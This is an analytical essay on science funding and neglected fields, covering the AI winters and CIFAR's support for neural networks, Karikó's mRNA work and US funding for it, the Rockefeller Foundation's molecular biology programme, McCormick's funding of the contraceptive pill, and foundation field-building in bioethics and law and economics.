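Many histories describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when funding and confidence collapsed. They usually blame a 1973 report that James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, wrote for Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer research that helped explain the brain, but opposed attempts to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

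Lighthill's report was therefore not aimed at neural networks in particular, and someone who studied them as models of the brain could even have claimed his support. Haigh also thinks it is unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused funding to collapse internationally.

American funding did become stricter in 1973, when Congress prohibited ARPA from paying for work not directly related to military needs. This seems to have been a further step after the amendment that hurt Rosenblatt. But neural network researchers had so little ARPA money that they could hardly have lost much under the new law. The law threatened the large symbolic AI laboratories more.

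Haigh doubts that there was a general winter even for symbolic AI. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had about 3,500, or one in every eleven association members. The association's total membership grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

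These figures are good evidence that interest in AI was spreading, but they do not measure funding. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so membership can rise while grants fall. Haigh accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered, and points out that their researchers were the most likely to give speeches and write memoirs. The figures also cover AI as a whole, so neural network research could have been in serious trouble while membership tripled.

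### A boom at the wrong time

The better-documented AI winter began in the late 1980s, after a bubble in expert systems, symbolic programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Neural network research was booming at the same time.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train networks with several layers. The method, called back-propagation, measures the error at the output and works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect that error. It then adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. One small network learned exclusive or after 2,232 presentations of the four possible inputs. Papert asked whether people should be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. A larger network, NETtalk, learned to pronounce English text. It reached 95 per cent accuracy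 on its 1,024 training words and 78 per cent on new text from the same speaker.

Researchers rushed into the field. A neural network meeting in California had 60 participants in 1985, and a conference in San Diego drew 1,500 two years later. At a 1986 meeting in Utah, a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from 1963 without knowing that Widrow was in the room. Widrow had spent the intervening years applying his methods in signal processing, so part of the field had survived under another name. Hinton says in U of T News' *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of Computing', given to Hinton* that many psychologists also believed in neural networks when computer scientists did not.

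DARPA became interested too. Its study of the field, which Widrow directed, finished in February 1988 and led to a proposal to spend $390 million on an eight-year programme. According to the study, DARPA had abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out the exclusive-or problem. By then the agency had adopted the simple version of the story, although it had never given Rosenblatt much money.

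Not everyone in AI shared the enthusiasm of the boom. Graeme Hirst, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, recalls in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* that when Hinton arrived there in 1987, most people in AI thought neural networks were going nowhere. During the 1990s, many computer scientists who had been enthusiastic lost interest. Large networks were slow and difficult to train, and other statistical methods often did as well with less trouble. Yann LeCun, who had worked in Hinton's laboratory, built networks at AT&T's Bell Labs that could read handwriting, but few people thought they would work on photographs of ordinary scenes.

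### The Canadian programme

Hinton had moved to Toronto with help from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that gets much of its money from governments and supports groups of researchers who mostly hold posts elsewhere. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Sandusky (2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*) writes that the programme aimed to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that could learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for ten years, and its early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Sebastian Seung.

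The plan's backers at CIFAR came from outside computer science. Its president, Chaviva Hošek, had been a professor of English literature and a minister in the Ontario government. Mel Silverman, a senior executive who helped sketch out the proposal, was a professor of medicine. A panel of computer scientists would probably have turned the plan down, because most of them then thought little of neural networks. Hošek and Silverman knew less about the field but were also less committed to the prevailing view, and they could judge how good the researchers were and how ambitious the question was.

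Much of the programme's money went towards bringing researchers together. Hinton told U of T News that the most useful meetings were unofficial ones, held before a Vancouver conference that he, LeCun and Bengio attended every year. The group was small and everyone knew the basics, so they could spend the time on unpublished ideas. In 2005 the programme also held a week-long summer school in Toronto for 28 students chosen by competition. Hinton modelled it on an earlier school he had led in San Diego. More than 2,700 people have since attended the school and its successors. The programme was building the field on a very small scale, when few students had a career reason to enter it.

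Some accounts put the programme's budget at about $10 million over ten years, others at about $10 million a year. The smaller figure is much more likely. *It’s only impossible until it’s not*, CIFAR's timeline of its history, lists a $10 million donation from 2016 as the largest gift ever made to the institute. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) reports that Ontario agreed in 2018 to give the whole institute $4 million a year. One unfashionable programme is unlikely to have already been getting more than twice that in 2004. At $1 million a year, an even split among 15 researchers would have given each less than $70,000, useful for travel, meetings and a student or two but not enough to run a large laboratory.

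CIFAR was also patient. According to the programme's current page, *Learning in Machines & Brains*, CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, four years before the result that made the approach famous. That result came in a 2012 competition to recognise objects in photographs, where a network built by Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever made little more than half as many errors as the next-best entry.

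### How much credit does CIFAR deserve?

Hinton said in 2019 that he would never have moved to Canada without CIFAR, but he told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he came partly because of its fellowship. The weaker claim is probably safer, because he made the stronger one when Ontario had just cancelled the rest of its funding for CIFAR. Even if the stronger claim is true, it shows only that Canada would not have had Hinton, who might well have done the same research in another country. CIFAR's timeline also dates his involvement too early, listing him among the first researchers in its 1983 AI programme, although other CIFAR pages say he joined in 1987.

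The main ideas behind the 2012 result predated the programme. Hinton described the winning entry as LeCun's type of network "with a few extra tricks". LeCun had developed that type at Bell Labs long before 2004, and back-propagation was older still. Google was using LeCun's method by 2010 to blur faces and number plates in its street photographs, so at least one large company had already seen its value.

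Researchers had faster chips and larger datasets than in the 1990s, and CIFAR had little to do with either. Krizhevsky trained the network on graphics chips designed for video games, which did the necessary arithmetic far faster than ordinary processors. He also had more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which another group had assembled. The CIFAR-10 dataset, which Hinton's group released in 2009, contained only 60,000 small images. CIFAR itself links the success of neural networks to improvements in computing power. Once the chips and photographs existed, someone would probably have used them to train a large network before long.

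Hinton also had funding from Canada's federal research council for science and engineering, and most CIFAR members had university salaries, so the field did not survive on CIFAR's support alone. Without CIFAR, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio would probably have kept working on neural networks, but with less contact with each other and fewer students.

That contact may still have mattered a great deal. Few people in 2004 knew how to train networks with many layers, and much of this knowledge was practical and unpublished. The meetings and summer schools spread it among researchers who were ready to use the new chips and data when they arrived. The programme plausibly brought the breakthrough forward by a year or two, though nobody can measure this. At about $1 million a year, it would have been cheap even if it had sped up a scientific advance of this size by only a few months. To judge CIFAR's skill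 at picking research, one would also have to count its programmes that never became famous.

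## How did messenger RNA get from rejected grants to vaccines?

Hinton and most of his colleagues had university salaries while neural networks were out of favour. The biochemist Katalin Karikó had much less security at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where she worked on messenger RNA (mRNA) for more than two decades in junior posts, relying on colleagues who could spare some money. She and the immunologist Drew Weissman made a discovery that Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, later used in their Covid vaccines. The two scientists shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine. Governments and investors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on mRNA well before the pandemic, so funders may have neglected Karikó more than they neglected her field, although many people now cite her career as an example of how science funding fails.

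### Why mRNA looked like a poor bet

A cell makes a protein by copying a gene from its DNA into mRNA and then reading the copy. If doctors could put artificial mRNA into a patient's cells, the cells would make whatever protein it encoded, such as a missing hormone or a piece of a virus for the immune system to learn to recognise. Manufacturers wouldn't have to grow viruses or cells in bulk, and could adapt a vaccine to a new virus by changing the mRNA sequence. The mRNA would soon break down and wouldn't alter the patient's DNA.

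By the early 1990s there was some evidence that this could work. The Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications that enabled the development of effective mRNA* (2023), a scientific background paper by two members of the prize committee, describes two experiments. In 1990, mRNA injected into muscle produced protein, and in 1993, an mRNA vaccine gave mice an immune response to a flu protein. But enzymes in the body quickly destroy mRNA, the immune system reacts to it as if it were a virus, and it can't easily cross a cell's oily membrane.

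Most vaccine researchers therefore preferred other methods. They first tried DNA because it is more stable than messenger RNA, then turned to engineered viruses, which can enter cells unaided. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2021) says that research money went to types of vaccine that had already proved safe and effective.

Fatty particles eventually solved the problems of breakdown and delivery. In the 1980s Philip Felgner made lipids (fat-like molecules) with a positive charge, which stick to negatively charged mRNA and help it enter cells. They worked well in laboratory dishes but caused side effects in animals. Pieter Cullis's group at the University of British Columbia then developed lipids whose charge depends on acidity. In an acidic solution they are positively charged and trap the mRNA inside a tiny particle called a lipid nanoparticle. In the body they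 lose their charge, which makes them less toxic. Companies later screened many of these lipids to find better ones.

Finding a safe way to deliver mRNA took a long time. Before the Covid vaccines, US regulators had approved only one drug that used lipid nanoparticles to carry genetic material, in 2018. Lee and colleagues report that the particles then fell out of favour because of their side effects. A grant reviewer in 1990 would have been right to think that nobody knew how to deliver mRNA safely.

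Karikó and Weissman dealt with the inflammation. They gave laboratory-made mRNA for an HIV protein to dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to an infection. The cells made the protein but also became activated, as they would when detecting a virus. At first this seemed useful, since a vaccine has to provoke an immune response. But Karikó also wanted to use mRNA to replace missing proteins, and inflammation was harmful for that purpose.

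The two scientists then compared RNA from different sources and found that bacterial RNA and laboratory-made mRNA activated the dendritic cells, while some types of RNA from more complex organisms did not. Those organisms chemically modify many of the nucleosides, or building blocks, in their RNA. Karikó and Weissman made mRNA with various modified nucleosides and reported in 2005 that the dendritic cells showed little or no reaction when a modified form, such as pseudouridine, replaced the nucleoside uridine. In 2008 they reported that cells also made more protein from the modified mRNA, partly because it was less likely to trigger an antiviral defence that shuts down protein production.

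The German company CureVac used unmodified mRNA in its Covid vaccine, which provided a rough test of how much modification mattered. CureVac gave a lower dose than its two rivals, and its vaccine produced fewer protective antibodies and worked less well. The Nobel Prize paper concludes that modification was critical because it let the other companies use higher doses without too much inflammation. That is plausible, but CureVac also ran its main trial later, when the virus had evolved to resist antibodies better. Some experimental cancer vaccines have produced immune responses without modification, so it isn't essential for every use.

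### Karikó at Penn

According to *Katalin Karikó*, Rockefeller University's profile of her for a scientific prize, Karikó left Hungary for the United States in 1985 after her research funding there ran out. In 1989 the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan hired her at Penn as a research assistant professor, a post without tenure. They got human cells to make large amounts of a protein that helps break down blood clots, but every grant application she wrote failed. The profile suggests that reviewers may have doubted whether a basic scientist in a clinical department could do what large, experienced mRNA groups would not attempt.

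Penn limited how long she could stay in her post without a promotion. When she reached that limit in 1995, she could leave or accept a demotion, and she took the demotion. When Barnathan left for a job in industry, David Langer, a young doctor she had trained, persuaded the head of neurosurgery to take her on. She met Weissman in 1997.

Her lack of grants continued to count against her. She recalls yearly meetings at which her department head complained about her "dollars per net square footage" of laboratory space, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’*, which is based partly on her autobiography. Laboratories are expensive, so a university that relies on grants has some reason to use such a measure, but it meant that Penn left the judgement of her work to outside reviewers. Each rejection weakened her position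 at Penn, which must have made her next application look weaker too. Barnathan and Langer also thought that her blunt manner sometimes hurt her cause.

The 2005 discovery did little to help her at first. According to the Good Science Project's *Reupping an Article on Katalin Kariko*, Science and Nature both rejected the paper, and Nature called it an "incremental contribution". For a long time, other scientists cited the published version only a few times a year, and the conference invitations she and Weissman expected never came. In 2009 she asked Penn to restore her old rank and, by her account, was told she was "not of faculty quality".

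In 2013 Karikó gave an invited lecture in Mainz, where she met Ugur Sahin, the head of BioNTech, and recommended modified mRNA to him (Okuyama, 2022, *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*). She joined BioNTech that year. She later told a Nobel Foundation interviewer that Penn had forced her to retire (Fortune, 2023). In its statement after the Nobel Prize, Penn praised her contributions and listed several posts she had held, but did not address her demotion. The university has earned more than $1 billion from licensing patents on her and Weissman's discoveries.

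The claim that Karikó never won a federal grant rests partly on her own words. Medical Xpress' *Katalin Kariko, scientific maverick who paved way for mRNA vaccines* (2023) quotes what she used to tell her mother, with a laugh: "I never in my life get (federal) grants." The Good Science Project claims more narrowly that NIH never funded her mRNA research, despite repeated applications.

### Who else was paying?

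Lalani, Nagar and colleagues give the most careful count of US government spending in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (BMJ, 2023). They used patents and histories of the vaccines to list 205 researchers, then looked up the NIH grants behind those researchers' papers. They counted a grant as directly related only if one of the 205 led it and its title and summary concerned one of four inventions: lipid nanoparticles, ways to make or modify mRNA, the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein, or the technology for turning mRNA into vaccines. Only 34 of 2,676 grants qualified.

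They added spending by the Department of Defense and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medicines for emergencies. The table gives their figures in millions of 2022 dollars.

| | Research and development, 1985–2019 | Research and development, January 2020 to March 2022 | Vaccine purchases, January 2020 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
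| NIH | 116 | 540 | – |
| BARDA | 148 | 1,825 | 21,842 |
| Department of Defense | 72 | – | 7,368 |
| Total | 337 | 2,366 | 29,210 |

The US government spent $31.9 billion in total, only about 1 per cent of it before the pandemic. It spent most of the rest on finished vaccines, so the total is a poor measure of how well the US supported the research.

Most of the $337 million also came late. BARDA's entire contribution was a 2016 award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine, and DARPA began investing in the area only in 2011. Lalani and colleagues found no more than one directly related NIH grant in any year from 1985 to 2001, the period when reviewers were rejecting Karikó's applications and Penn demoted her. By 2019 there were 21, worth more than $10 million that year.

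The count has an important weakness as a measure of neglect because it starts from people who contributed to successful vaccines and so leaves out NIH grants for mRNA projects that led nowhere. Lalani and colleagues also deliberately excluded another 603 grants, worth $5.9 billion, as only indirectly related. They cite a broader study that put NIH spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at $943 million, eight times their own NIH figure. Research on HIV vaccines, cancer and other coronaviruses also produced methods that the mRNA companies needed.

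Other countries also provided funding. Canada funded Cullis's work on lipids, and Germany funded Sahin and his colleague Özlem Türeci from the late 1990s. *How Did We Get Here*, a review of vaccines and public hesitancy, also mentions early research in France, Belgium and Poland, as well as Steve Pascolo, a CureVac scientist who was the first person to receive an mRNA vaccine.

Private investors were slow to fund mRNA. Karikó says in Billy Penn's *Dr. Katalin Karikó is now VP at BioNTech* that when she approached venture capitalists in New York in her early years at Penn, they promised money and then stopped returning her calls. CureVac began in 2000 and BioNTech in 2008. Interest grew after 2010, when the Harvard biologist Derrick Rossi used Karikó and Weissman's modified mRNA to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. His result helped launch Moderna that year.

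In October 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million over five years, on top of $0.7 million that spring. According to the company's announcement, the money was for drugs that make the patient's cells produce antibodies (Moderna 2013), so calling it an early grant for a Moderna vaccine is misleading. The technology was similar, though, and DARPA also funded CureVac, which did make vaccines. The award was small compared with Moderna's other funding. Seven weeks later the company reported that it had secured more than $415 million from investors, drug companies and government (Moderna 2013). DARPA's maximum contribution was about 6 per cent of that. The award may have mattered more as a sign of official confidence, as Lalani and colleagues suggest, but by then many investors were already convinced.

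The drug company Merck agreed to pay Moderna $50 million in cash and invest another $50 million (Vermes, 2015, *Merck & Co. Jumps Into RNA Frenzy With $100 Million Bet*). The Gates Foundation promised up to $20 million for work on HIV prevention, and further projects could bring the total to $100 million (Moderna, 2016).

mRNA was probably a neglected field in the United States in the 1990s, but it no longer was by about 2013. Karikó was neglected for longer. In the year she left Penn, a company founded partly on her discovery had already secured more money than Lalani and colleagues could trace in 35 years of US government research spending.

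### Would an early grant have made a difference?

A grant in 1990 might not have produced a vaccine much sooner, because good lipid nanoparticles weren't developed until many years later. Other scientists were getting close to part of the 2005 discovery. In 2004, a group led by Caetano Reis e Sousa independently found that uridine-rich RNA provokes immune cells. Someone else might have thought of modifying the uridine within a few years, though it helped that Karikó knew RNA chemistry well and had a reason to want mRNA that caused no inflammation.

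Even a short delay could have led to many more deaths, because the pandemic arrived only three years after modified mRNA vaccines against Zika first showed promise in animals. If Karikó had quit in 1995 and the discovery had come five years later, the mRNA vaccines might not have been ready in 2020. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year, and the other kinds would still have saved many lives without the mRNA vaccines.

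The Good Science Project doubts that funding people instead of projects would have helped Karikó. In 1995 she was a 40-year-old researcher from a little-known university, without famous mentors, who had just been demoted. A programme like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's would have had no reason to choose her. The Good Science Project suggests supporting many more people with unpopular ideas, and argues that funding 10,000 of them would be worthwhile even if only one achieved as much as mRNA did.

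Those bets would cost $30 billion at $3 million each over ten years, or about 7 per cent of NIH's 2021 budget each year. That could be a good use of the money if the odds were one in 10,000, but nobody knows the odds. It would be cheaper for universities to stop judging scientists who already have promising results mainly by their grant income. Penn could have given Karikó a stable junior post and a small research budget for a tiny fraction of what it later earned from her work.

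### Cuts after the vaccines worked

The two vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic Covid cases in their original trials. Five years later, the US government cut its support for the technology. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine (The Cancer Letter, *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*). On 5 August HHS (2025) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development under BARDA, which affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million.

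Some of that $500 million had never been awarded. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists cancelled contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, contracts that continued without their mRNA work, and rejected proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others. HHS allowed some final-stage contracts to finish but said it would start no new mRNA projects, according to ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025). BioPharm International's *Reaction and Fallout as HHS ‘Winds Down’ mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) adds that the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA within the department.

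Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified the decision by saying that the vaccines do not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as Covid and flu. Antibody levels fall fairly soon after vaccination, and people needed boosters against the Omicron variant. But the vaccines protect against severe disease and death, so their weaker protection against infection is a poor reason to stop developing them. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told AJMC, a medical news outlet, that the decision was "just wrong" and could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic.

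NIH was still funding RNA vaccine research in late 2025. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) lists 178 active grants related to RNA vaccines, worth $1.65 billion, based on a search of NIH's database between August and December. Of these, 75 focused on viruses, 46 on general RNA technology and 19 on cancer.

The $1.65 billion is the total for grants that began from 1997 to 2025, and it probably includes a lot of research on other subjects. One $31 million grant on myeloma, a blood cancer, has led to 168 papers, which suggests a large programme in which RNA vaccines play a small part. R01s, the standard NIH grants for single research projects, made up 67 of the 178 grants but only $139 million of the total. Chandrabhatla and colleagues did not compare their total with earlier years, so the total doesn't show whether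 NIH support was rising or falling.

BARDA's cuts affected a later stage of development, when companies need money to test vaccines in people. Companies may still pay for cancer vaccines themselves, because they can expect to sell them. They have less reason to develop a vaccine against a flu strain that may never spread among people, even if the technology has worked before.

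## What can a single private funder achieve?

Foundations and rich individuals are sometimes the first to pay for work that others avoid, and some have achieved a great deal with modest sums. The Rockefeller Foundation helped bring physics and chemistry into biology in the 1930s, one wealthy woman paid for most of the research behind the contraceptive pill, and a few foundations helped turn bioethics into a profession. Other supporters eventually took over in all three areas. Groups working on nuclear weapons policy had more trouble when the MacArthur Foundation, their largest foundation funder, decided to leave the field.

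### Warren Weaver's programme

Before the Second World War, the US government and American companies mostly paid for research that they ran themselves. Kohler's *The Management of Science* describes the large private foundations as the most important patrons of university science. The Rockefeller charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments, and most of it at a few strong institutions. The universities then decided what to study. By the mid-1920s, the universities had grown too large for the charities, with their fixed endowments, to influence science as a whole by funding buildings and endowments.

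In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician with a background in classical physics, in charge of its natural sciences division. He thought biologists would make faster progress with the tools of physics and chemistry. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates his programme from 1933 to 1951. In 1938 he named the work molecular biology, as it is still called.

Weaver relied mainly on project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year, usually ran for three years, and often went to physical scientists and biologists working together. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. Funding all 39 at once at that average would have cost about $260,000 a year, not counting fellowships or the larger grants he later made to institutions.

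Much of the money went on new techniques. Weaver paid for the chemist Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University to use heavy water in biological research, and for Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. He also paid The Svedberg to develop the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules such as proteins by spinning them very fast, and helped buy several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. A fellowship programme trained younger scientists.

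The grants also changed who worked on biochemistry. Most of the people Weaver funded in that area were chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians or biologists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were notably absent. A panel of those leaders would be unlikely to have made the same choices. Like the CIFAR officials who later backed neural networks, Weaver judged the field as an outsider. By the late 1930s, a new generation of biochemists could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and many of them came from his programme.

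According to Kohler, Weaver wanted areas with some past success and great potential, where results wouldn't require a huge investment but extra money would still make a difference. He did not look for the emptiest fields, but he also left most nutrition research to government agencies and drug companies, which already supported it well. In 1938 he called biophysics "an orphan subject" because able young physicists saw little chance of a permanent job in it. Changing that would have required the foundation to fund professorships and laboratories and recruit people systematically, which it was unwilling to do.

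The programme had critics inside and outside the foundation. When the trustees reviewed the foundation's work in 1934, during the Depression, one of them wanted to move much of the money to the study of crime. Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research and chaired a group of outside experts, objected that scientists would drift into Weaver's subjects to get grants. He also found it "anomalous" that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology. David Edsall, a trustee and dean of Harvard Medical School, expected profound results, but only after a few decades of slow work.

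The critics had some reason to be sceptical. Weaver had asked the trustees whether science could breed "superior men" and make human behaviour rational, and his programme achieved neither. Raymond Fosdick, the lawyer who wrote the review, urged caution but kept the programme. Kohler thinks the shortage of money even helped, because it forced Weaver to drop side interests such as earth science and concentrate on one theme.

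### Did Rockefeller create molecular biology?

*A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, a post on an internet forum, claims that Weaver "basically created the field". Historians are more careful, though *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* notes that many of them give Weaver and the foundation a vital role in its early days. Kohler credits Weaver with changing the direction of several disciplines, especially biochemistry. In 1936, Weaver himself admitted that a considerable part of the money had only increased the quantity of research, without changing its nature or quality. He thought the programme's main success lay in a smaller number of projects that would not otherwise have happened, and that most of their value was still to come.

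In 1982, the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view of the Rockefeller Foundation's role in molecular biology. According to García Deister's summary in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am accepted that the foundation had sped up the study of life at the molecular level by moving techniques from physics into biology, which she called a "colonisation". But she argued that it had contributed little to the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. By then, a world war had tied university research much more closely to the aims of governments. Four other historians each published a reply.

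García Deister warns that hindsight can make Weaver's plan look more far-sighted than it may have been. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how a bacterium switches certain genes on and off, and many histories present their result as the solution to one of the fundamental problems the foundation wanted scientists to solve. In a later book, Kohler himself argued that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

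Kohler and Abir-Am disagree less than they seem to, because Kohler mainly describes changes in the 1930s and Abir-Am asks what created a discipline 30 years later. Kohler's evidence for the earlier changes is good, although he relied heavily on the foundation's own archive, where Weaver is naturally at the centre of events. He also shows that reformers in genetics, embryology and other fields were already promoting physical and chemical methods. Someone would therefore probably have brought the new instruments into biology without Weaver, but American academics had few other sources of research money in the 1930s, so the delay could have lasted years. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* concludes that the field had many origins, which is probably the safest view.

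### McCormick and the contraceptive pill

Weaver gave small grants to dozens of groups. Katharine McCormick gave large sums to one laboratory because she wanted one product.

In 1951 Gregory Pincus and his colleague Min-Chueh Chang began studying the effects of the hormone progesterone in rabbits, encouraged by the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger. Pincus had lost his position at Harvard because of bad publicity about his experiments on in vitro fertilisation, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Gregory Goodwin Pincus (1903-1967)*. He now worked at a small private foundation he had helped set up in Worcester, Massachusetts. PBS's *Gregory Pincus (1903-1967)* says the foundation struggled to pay its staff each week.

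Sanger introduced him to McCormick on 8 June 1953, and PBS reports that McCormick wrote him a $40,000 cheque at the end of the meeting. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control*, she then gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year, and more than $2 million in total. In a letter to American Heritage's *Sex Issue* (1993), a lawyer recalled that his job at a Chicago bank had included making sure her money reached Worcester every month.

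US regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. At the stated rate, McCormick would have paid between $1.1 million and $1.3 million by the end of that year, so the total of more than $2 million probably includes later payments. She clearly paid for most of the work, but she can't have been quite the "sole and entire funder" that Philanthropy Roundtable calls her, since Pincus and Chang had started two years before they met her. Even after adjusting for prices, which had doubled since the 1930s, Pincus received more than ten times as much each year as one of Weaver's typical projects.

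Opponents of the research made it unattractive to other funders. Ms.'s *The Forgotten Mother of the Contraceptive Pill* (2025) describes accusations by doctors and others that the work was dangerous, unethical and un-Christian. Massachusetts still had a law against contraceptives. An official who approved a grant would have had to defend it to legislators, and a drug company would have risked a boycott. A company can patent and sell a pill, unlike the basic research that Arrow wrote about, so industry stayed away mainly because of the controversy. McCormick therefore didn't have to support the field forever. Once the research had shown that a pill could work, the drug company G. D. Searle had good reason to sell it.

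McCormick refused Sanger's suggestion that she spread her money among several universities. She wanted a contraceptive in her lifetime and had little confidence in academic research. She moved from California to the east coast to follow the work. Her approach suited a goal that was easy to define and that experiments could test within a few years. It would have been a poor way to build molecular biology, where nobody knew in advance which discoveries would matter. It was also risky, because no second group would have been there to continue the work if Pincus had failed.

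Her impatience may also have harmed people in the early human trials of the pill. Ms. calls those trials "profoundly inhumane and exploitative", and a donor in a hurry had little reason to slow them down. Public funding did not guarantee better conduct. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, doctors working for the US government left hundreds of black men untreated for decades.

### How a few foundations built up bioethics

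The Tuskegee scandal and new procedures such as heart transplants raised ethical questions that American doctors had mostly neglected. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser argues that this neglect gave philosophers, theologians and other outsiders the chance to address them. He relies especially on a history by Robert Baker, who explains that from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics.

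Several foundations paid for the outsiders' work. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial funding for the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, organised workshops, invited visiting scholars and started what soon became the leading journal in the field. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid to create the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report on research with human subjects and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The Kennedy Foundation also funded teaching programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. The new field also received some public money from the National Endowment for the Humanities.

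Muehlhauser estimates that the funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks they probably played a major part in completely changing medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of medical schools required a course in the subject, and teachers could use *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* as a textbook. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in only 4.3 per cent of more than 400 large hospitals. After a presidential commission encouraged hospitals to set them up, the figure reached 60 per cent in 1985.

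Donors caused only part of this. Courts and government commissions created the demand for experts. Muehlhauser says the funders "got lucky" in how much effect their early efforts had, and Baker's comparison with Europe supports him. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained less important. An equally generous foundation might have achieved much less in Britain or the Netherlands.

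Muehlhauser got the impression from his reading that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the foundations that funded it early on, but he says it is hard to know. He also leaves open whether that growth was good. The first bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments, and they influenced laws and court decisions that still matter. If they were too cautious, the foundations' success did some harm.

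### Do the obvious methods work?

Funders call this kind of spending field-building when it is meant to create a research community as well as particular results. Muehlhauser looked at about half a dozen fields and movements besides bioethics and concluded that most of the obvious methods have been tried and often work. For academic research, these methods include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals. For an advocacy movement, they include student clubs, local meetings and popular media.

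The application of economics to law is a clear success of private funding. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and for fellowships that let economists earn law degrees. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one of his seminars, and 16 of his 33 fellows found academic jobs. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at leading law schools, which put pressure on other schools to follow. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989.

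Law and economics was also an unusually easy field to enter. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that newcomers could produce important work in weeks by applying basic economics to one area of law after another. Donors who copied Manne's seminars in a field without such easy discoveries might achieve far less with the same money.

Conservative donors at first had less success with public-interest law firms. They organised the firms by region, which tied the firms to local businessmen who dropped their free-market principles whenever regulation suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a harsh report on the effort for one of the donors, the Scaife Foundation. Over the following years many foundations stopped supporting the work he had criticised and funded new organisations instead. According to the political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser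 follows, the donors succeeded because they tried many different approaches, learned from the failures and trusted their own judgement of people more than numerical targets.

The fields Muehlhauser studied differed greatly in who funded them. Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mainly through large numbers of small donors. Free-market economics had support from big business, which stood to gain from lower taxes and less regulation, so its strategy may not work for ideas that don't benefit anyone rich. The fields also differed in how active their funders were and how much outside events helped them. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stayed small even though donors kept them going for decades.

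For his survey, Muehlhauser looked fairly thoroughly at bioethics but read or skimmed only some of its main histories, and he says his impressions of the other fields are even more likely to be mistaken. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it was in 2016, and partly because good sources existed. He found many of them in histories of philanthropy, so survivorship bias is likely. His survey is good evidence that workshops, fellowships and centres can build a field, but it does not show how often they fail.

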